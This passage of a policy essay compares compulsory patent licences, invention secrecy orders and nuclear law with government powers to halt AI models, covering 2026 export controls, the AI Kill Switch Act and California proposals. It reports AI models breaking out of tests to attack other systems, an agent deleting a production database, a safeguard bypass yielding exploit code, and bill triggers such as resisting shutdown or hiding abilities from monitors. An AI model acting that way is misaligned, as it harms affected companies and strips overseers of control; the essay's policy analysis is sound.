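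However, the public would have influence over a company's decisions through the fund's board, which would use its votes "to block decisions that hurt the American people", according to the bill summary quoted in Associated Press' *Bernie Sanders unveils plan to give the public direct ownership of AI* (2026). The board could also press a company to open its models to hospitals or competitors. But cheap access would reduce the company's profits and therefore the fund's payments to every American, so the board would have a financial reason to keep the models closed.

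## Ordering a developer to halt or withhold an AI model

A compulsory licence lets more people use an invention, whereas an order to stop, restrict or withhold an AI model lets fewer people use the model. Brazil issued a compulsory licence for efavirenz because patients needed the drug and Merck charged more than the country wanted to pay. A government halts a model because it considers the model dangerous, and it would have the same reason to act if the developer gave the model away.

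A halt order is also much easier to obey than an order to give access, since a company that runs its own model only has to switch it off. Keeping the weights secret helps, because the developer then holds all the copies. If the weights are already public, an order to the developer achieves little.

### A patent is not a permit to sell

A patent lets its owner stop others from making an invention but doesn't give the owner permission to use it, so a ban on a patented product takes away nothing that the patent granted. The US Supreme Court confirmed this in *Patterson v. Kentucky* (1878). Kentucky tested lamp oils for fire risk, and an inspector had condemned a patented oil called Aurora as unsafe. The patent's owner sold it anyway, and the Court upheld his conviction.

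The rules on compensation also differ. A firm that uses a patent under a compulsory licence benefits from the invention and pays the owner for it. When a state bans a product, nobody takes over the owner's business, and American courts have often refused compensation. In *Mugler v. Kansas* (1887), a brewer received no compensation when Kansas banned alcohol and his brewery lost most of its value. In 2002 the Supreme Court held that a 32-month ban on building near Lake Tahoe was not automatically a taking of property, so a developer would probably have a weak claim to compensation for a halt of a few weeks.

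### Secrecy orders on inventions

US patent law lets the government withhold dangerous inventions from the public. Under the Invention Secrecy Act of 1951, the Patent Office shows defence agencies any application that might affect national security. If the head of an agency decides that publication would be harmful, the Patent Office must withhold the patent and order the inventor to keep the invention secret. An inventor who deliberately breaks the order risks up to two years in prison.

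A secrecy order lasts at most a year, but the agency can renew it each year if it finds that the national interest still requires secrecy. This limit has often been weak. An order made during a national emergency lasts until six months after the emergency ends, and the emergency President Truman declared in 1950 continued until 1978. In the early 2020s about 6,000 orders were in force, most of them renewed from earlier years, according to figures the Federation of American Scientists obtained from the Patent Office.

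The inventor can appeal a secrecy order to the Secretary of Commerce, and can claim compensation for the damage it causes and for any use the government makes of the invention. If the inventor and the agency cannot agree on an amount, the agency may pay up to 75 per cent of what it considers fair, and the inventor can sue for more. But lost sales are hard to prove when the inventor could not show the product to customers. Publicity has sometimes worked better. Carl Nicolai, who had applied for a patent on a voice scrambler, received a secrecy order in April 1978. He went to the press, and the government withdrew the order that October.

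The Invention Secrecy Act would do little to control a closed AI model. It covers inventions in patent applications, and a developer that relies on secrecy may never file one. It also restricts disclosure, and OpenAI can sell GPT-4's answers without disclosing the model's weights. A secrecy order is therefore more like a ban on publishing weights than an order to stop running a model.

### Nuclear inventions

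Congress went further with nuclear weapons when it passed the Atomic Energy Act of 1954, which bars patents on inventions useful solely in atomic weapons. The bar applies automatically and has no end date. The Act also revoked existing patents of this kind and promised their owners just compensation. Inventors who cannot get a patent or a royalty may apply to the government for an award.

The same Act allowed compulsory licences on other nuclear patents. After a hearing, the Atomic Energy Commission could declare that a patent affected the public interest if the invention was of primary importance to nuclear energy. A company in the industry could then apply for a licence if the patent owner would not offer reasonable terms. The owner received a reasonable royalty, which took account of the owner's development costs and any federal funding. This power covered only patents applied for before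 September 1979, so it has expired.

Congress could encourage one use of nuclear technology and prevent another partly because a bomb trigger and a reactor part are different inventions. The uses of an AI model are harder to separate, because the same ability to find flaws in software helps a defender repair a system and an attacker break into it.

The Atomic Energy Act also distinguishes between stopping a reactor and taking it over. If Congress declares war or a national emergency, the nuclear regulator may suspend a reactor's licence or take over and operate the reactor. The Act requires compensation for damage caused by operating the reactor, but not for suspending the licence. Under a similar rule for AI, a government would compensate a developer for making it serve others, but not necessarily for making it stop.

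The Act's controls on nuclear information failed once the information had spread. In March 1979 a federal judge barred the magazine *The Progressive* from publishing an article on how a hydrogen bomb works. The government dropped the case in September, after a newspaper printed similar information.

### The June 2026 export controls

Export controls imposed on 12 June 2026 led Anthropic to withdraw Fable 5 and Mythos 5 from all customers three days after releasing them. Both use the same underlying model, but Fable had strong safeguards for general use, while Mythos had fewer and went only to a small group of trusted partners for defensive cybersecurity. The order covered all foreign nationals, including those employed by Anthropic, according to the company's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). In *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude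 Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, the law firm Greenberg Traurig noted that this was the first known use of American export controls against a particular leading AI model.

The letter gave no details of the danger. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) later explained that Amazon researchers had found a way around Fable's safeguards. They got the model to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic reported that weaker models it tested, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could do the same. If so, stopping Fable removed little of the danger, because attackers could use the other models. But this account comes from Anthropic, which wanted its models back in use, and the government has not published its evidence.

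According to Just Security, the government did not publish the order or its legal basis either. According to Lawfare, Commerce had most likely sent an "is informed" letter, which can immediately require a company to get an export licence, without public consultation. An essay on the Harvard Law Review blog questioned whether the provisions Commerce cited fitted the case. One concerns military-intelligence users from certain countries, such as Russia and China, yet the order covered foreigners from every country. The other allows interim controls on emerging technology that is essential to national security, which seems a better fit.

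S&P Global (2026) reported that Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge of export controls, told a House committee in July that other agencies had not reviewed the decision and did not need to. A court challenge would also have been difficult because the Export Control Reform Act exempts these decisions from the usual judicial review of agency decisions. Anthropic would probably have had to argue that Commerce had exceeded its powers or violated the Constitution.

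On 26 June, Commerce let some American organisations use Mythos again. Howard Lutnick, the Commerce Secretary, wrote that work with Anthropic had produced "significant progress", according to Fortune (2026). Commerce lifted the controls on 30 June, and both models returned the next day. By then Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocked the reported technique in more than 99 per cent of cases, though it also blocked harmless coding requests more often.

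DW reports that Lutnick lifted the controls on the models after Anthropic agreed, among other things, to proactively look for security problems. Anthropic also promised to give the government earlier access to some future models, staff to help test them, and computing power for research. Some of this continued earlier cooperation, and it may be sensible policy. But a halt order without published conditions for lifting it lets officials ask for concessions unrelated to the original danger, and the company loses sales every day that it refuses.

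Kelley (2026) reported in *Industry and academia call on administration to free Anthropic’s AI model* that more than 30 people from industry and universities signed a letter against the controls. The signers cited international competition and the need to fix weaknesses in computer networks. Mythos was a tool for cyber defenders, so withdrawing it did some harm to security, though it may also have done some good.

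### The AI Kill Switch Act

Ted Lieu, a Democratic congressman from California, called the June order "a blunt trade instrument". Lieu (2026) argued in *AI is already too powerful* that it offered no option between doing nothing and a shutdown felt around the world. On 23 July he and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced a bill to create a purpose-built power.

The *AI Kill Switch Act* (H.R. 9917), a 2026 US House bill, would require companies to maintain the ability to restrict or shut down certain AI systems. It covers systems whose development used more than $100 million worth of computing at American cloud prices. The company must also offer the system to others, for example through an API, and have earned at least $500 million from it in the previous calendar year. The Department of Homeland Security would update these definitions every year.

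The department could issue an emergency order after finding that one of the following had happened outside structured testing:

- The system sabotaged or interfered with a lawful instruction to shut it down.
- The system did something unintended that killed at least ten people or caused at least $100 million in economic damage.
- The system concealed an ability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism.
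- The system pursued a goal that its developer or operator had not intended, for instance by changing its own safety restrictions or gaining access to its own weights.

The Homeland Security Secretary would consult the Commerce Secretary and the Director of National Intelligence before issuing an order, which would have to be proportionate to the incident. Anadolu Agency explains that the government could start by limiting access, reducing computing power or disabling one ability before it suspended the whole system. The developer would carry out the order, so officials would not get a switch of their own. The developer would also have to preserve the weights so it could restore the model if the order turned out to be a mistake.

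A developer could be fined up to $20 million a day for defying an emergency order and up to $2 million a day for other violations. A company that earned $500 million a year from its system would take in about $1.4 million a day, so the larger fine would put strong pressure on it to comply, but much less on a company with a hundred times that revenue.

Lieu cited the June case in support of the bill, but it is not clear that the bill's triggers would have covered it. The Amazon report described a way around safeguards but did not show that the system had caused great damage or escaped control. Lieu also mentions an AI agent that deleted a software company's entire production database in April. The trigger for unintended goals requires no minimum harm, so such an accident might permit an order if the agent's system was large enough, though a proportionate order might restrict only one function.

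The revenue test could also exempt new models. If the "technology" in the bill means a single model, Fable 5 could not have met the test in 2026 because it earned nothing in 2025. Homeland Security could fix this by changing the definition or by treating all versions of a model as one system.

On 26 November the bill was still in the House Homeland Security Committee, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). Lieu wanted it to pass before the Congress ends on 3 January. If it doesn't, supporters will have to reintroduce it. Its chances may then be better, because Democrats won majorities in both chambers in November (Lau, Frame and colleagues, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, 2026) and Lieu is joining the party's House leadership.

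### California's recommendations

California had considered a similar power before. In 2024 Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a bill that would have required large developers to have a kill switch. In September 2026, after several AI agents broke out of tests and attacked other companies' systems, he asked state agencies for recommendations that included a kill switch, according to CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026).

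The agencies' report, dated 16 November, would let state officials halt a model immediately if they had compelling evidence of an imminent catastrophe or a serious risk that humans would lose control. They would have to choose the least restrictive measure that removed the threat and lift the order once the imminent danger had passed. The developer could challenge the order and ask a court to block it temporarily. After each order, the state's emergency office would investigate and update its safety guidance, according to UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*.

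Officials would use the power when a company refused to contain its own system, according to CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*. A company that acted quickly could therefore avoid an order. Companies would have to report critical incidents within 48 hours. The current California rule and Lieu's bill allow 15 days, which would make an emergency power much less useful.

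Newsom presented the recommendations on 18 November. They are not law, and legislators could not introduce new bills until they returned on 7 December.

### Safeguards in a licence and in a halt order

The table compares the AI measures with Article 31, the part of TRIPS that governs compulsory licences.

| | Article 31 | June 2026 export controls | AI Kill Switch Act (bill) | California's recommendations |
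|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Any ground in national law, normally after the applicant has asked the owner for a licence | A national security concern, with no published threshold | A listed incident that has already happened | Compelling evidence of imminent catastrophe or a serious risk of losing control |
| Who decides | The national government, case by case | The Commerce Department | The Homeland Security Secretary, after consulting two other officials | State officials |
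| Limits on scope | Only what the purpose requires; non-exclusive and mainly for the domestic market | Two models, but all foreign nationals | Action proportionate to the incident | The least restrictive measure that removes the threat |
| End date | When the reasons for it end and are unlikely to return, with protection for the licensee | None published; Commerce lifted the controls after 18 days | None | When the imminent danger has passed |
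| Review | A court or independent higher authority | No ordinary judicial review | Reconsideration by the Secretary, then a federal appeals court | A court, which could block the order temporarily |
| Compensation | Adequate remuneration | None announced | None | None announced |

Lieu's bill has no rule for ending an order. The Secretary must choose a proportionate measure at the start but need not reconsider it after the developer fixes the problem. California's recommendation is better because it calls for officials to lift the order once the danger passes, but the officials who issued an order may be slow to admit it is no longer needed. A fixed end date would make them justify each renewal, as the Invention Secrecy Act does.

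One year would be far too long for an AI model. Under the earlier formula for a model whose profits fall quickly (*d* = 1, with a discount rate of 5 per cent), a halt that begins on the day of release costs the developer these shares of the model's total value:

| Length of halt | Share of value lost |
|---|---|
| 18 days | 5% |
| 30 days | 8% |
| 90 days | 23% |
| One year | 65% |

A 30-day order would cost the developer much less if the danger turned out to be small. Officials could renew it as often as fresh evidence justified, so it would not force the release of a dangerous model.

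Whether to compensate the developer is a harder question. If the model was about to cause a disaster, the developer has little claim to payment, and promising payment would weaken its incentive to prevent the danger. But if officials were wrong, one company and its customers have borne the losses from a precaution meant to protect everyone. A legislature could limit payment to orders that had no reasonable basis when officials issued them. A broader right to payment might make officials hesitate in a real emergency, when they must act before they are certain.

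The government also gave no public reasons for the June order. Anthropic accepts that the government should be able to block unsafe releases but wants a process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". Officials cannot always publish the evidence, because describing how to get around a model's safeguards would help attackers. They could still show the evidence to the developer and a judge, and publish the legal basis and the general kind of danger.

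### Models that are still under test

The Kill Switch Act might not have covered an incident that OpenAI disclosed two days before Lieu and Moran introduced the bill. OpenAI said that its models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and a more advanced unreleased model, had broken out of a test and into Hugging Face's systems. Broadband Breakfast and Anadolu Agency both point out that the bill excludes incidents during structured testing and covers only systems a company offers to others.

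The bill's exclusion for testing may not cover the attack. The bill defines red-teaming, in which testers deliberately look for a system's weaknesses, as taking place in a controlled environment. The government could argue that the models left that environment when they reached Hugging Face's computers, so the attack happened outside the test. A developer would reply that the test was still running.

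That argument would not help with the unreleased model, because OpenAI did not offer it to others and had no revenue from it. Congress could close this gap by dropping the revenue and customer tests for emergency orders and relying on the computing threshold alone. The exclusion for testing could then apply only while a model stayed inside its controlled environment, so researchers could still provoke dangerous behaviour there without risking an order.

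California's proposals would apply earlier in a model's development. The state would require independent safety testing throughout training, development and deployment, and could limit the use of AI to build its own successors without human input, according to Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026). Testers might then find a dangerous model before it went on sale. Halting such a model would mean stopping its internal use or further training. The developer would lose research time rather than sales, and officials would need access to its premises or records to check that it had obeyed.

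### Misuse and false assurance

Adam Thierer thinks the bill is more likely to create new problems than to stop a rogue system. In Reason's *'AI Kill Switch Act' Won't Stop Rogue AI*, he calls a government kill switch over communications technology "an extraordinarily dangerous capability if it's abused". An administration might use a kill switch against a company it disliked, or to suppress speech. The article cites a 2010 proposal for an internet kill switch, which failed partly because of similar fears.

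Supporters can answer that the government already restricted two models in June under export control law, which has fewer limits. A statute that defines the triggers, requires a proportionate measure and allows court review would leave less room for abuse if officials had to use it instead of export controls. Lieu's bill would add a new power but leave officials free to keep using export controls.

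Court review also takes time. Under the bill, a developer has 48 hours to ask the Secretary to reconsider an order, which remains in force meanwhile. If the Secretary doesn't answer within five days, the request is denied. The developer may go to the federal appeals court in Washington, but the bill sets no deadline for a ruling. A president who halted a model in the last week of an election campaign might achieve his aim before any judge had read the evidence. California's route to a temporary court block would be a better protection if judges were willing to question officials who claimed an emergency. In the dispute over Anthropic and the Pentagon, the Washington appeals court refused to suspend the government's action.

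Thierer also fears "a sort of false baseline of safety", in which companies meet the government's minimum and stop competing to do better. The bill is open to this objection because it requires little beyond incident reports and the ability to switch a system off. Being able to switch a system off does not make it safe while it is running, and a shutdown may come too late if the system has already copied its weights elsewhere or damaged other computers. Independent testing, as California proposes, would reduce the risk but might become another minimum that companies merely try to pass. The objection is weaker against the shutdown requirement, because a developer that cannot stop its own model is less safe whatever else it does.

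His last objection is that "American law does not govern Chinese systems", so halt orders could put American developers at a disadvantage. The strength of this objection depends on what foreign models can do. If Anthropic was right that Kimi K2.7 could reproduce what alarmed the government in June, the controls took a product away from American companies while attackers could still get the same help from a Chinese model. If an American model is well ahead of every other, a halt keeps a dangerous ability from attackers until a rival catches up, which has recently taken months. Defenders could use that time to repair their systems, and could repair more if the order let them keep using the model.
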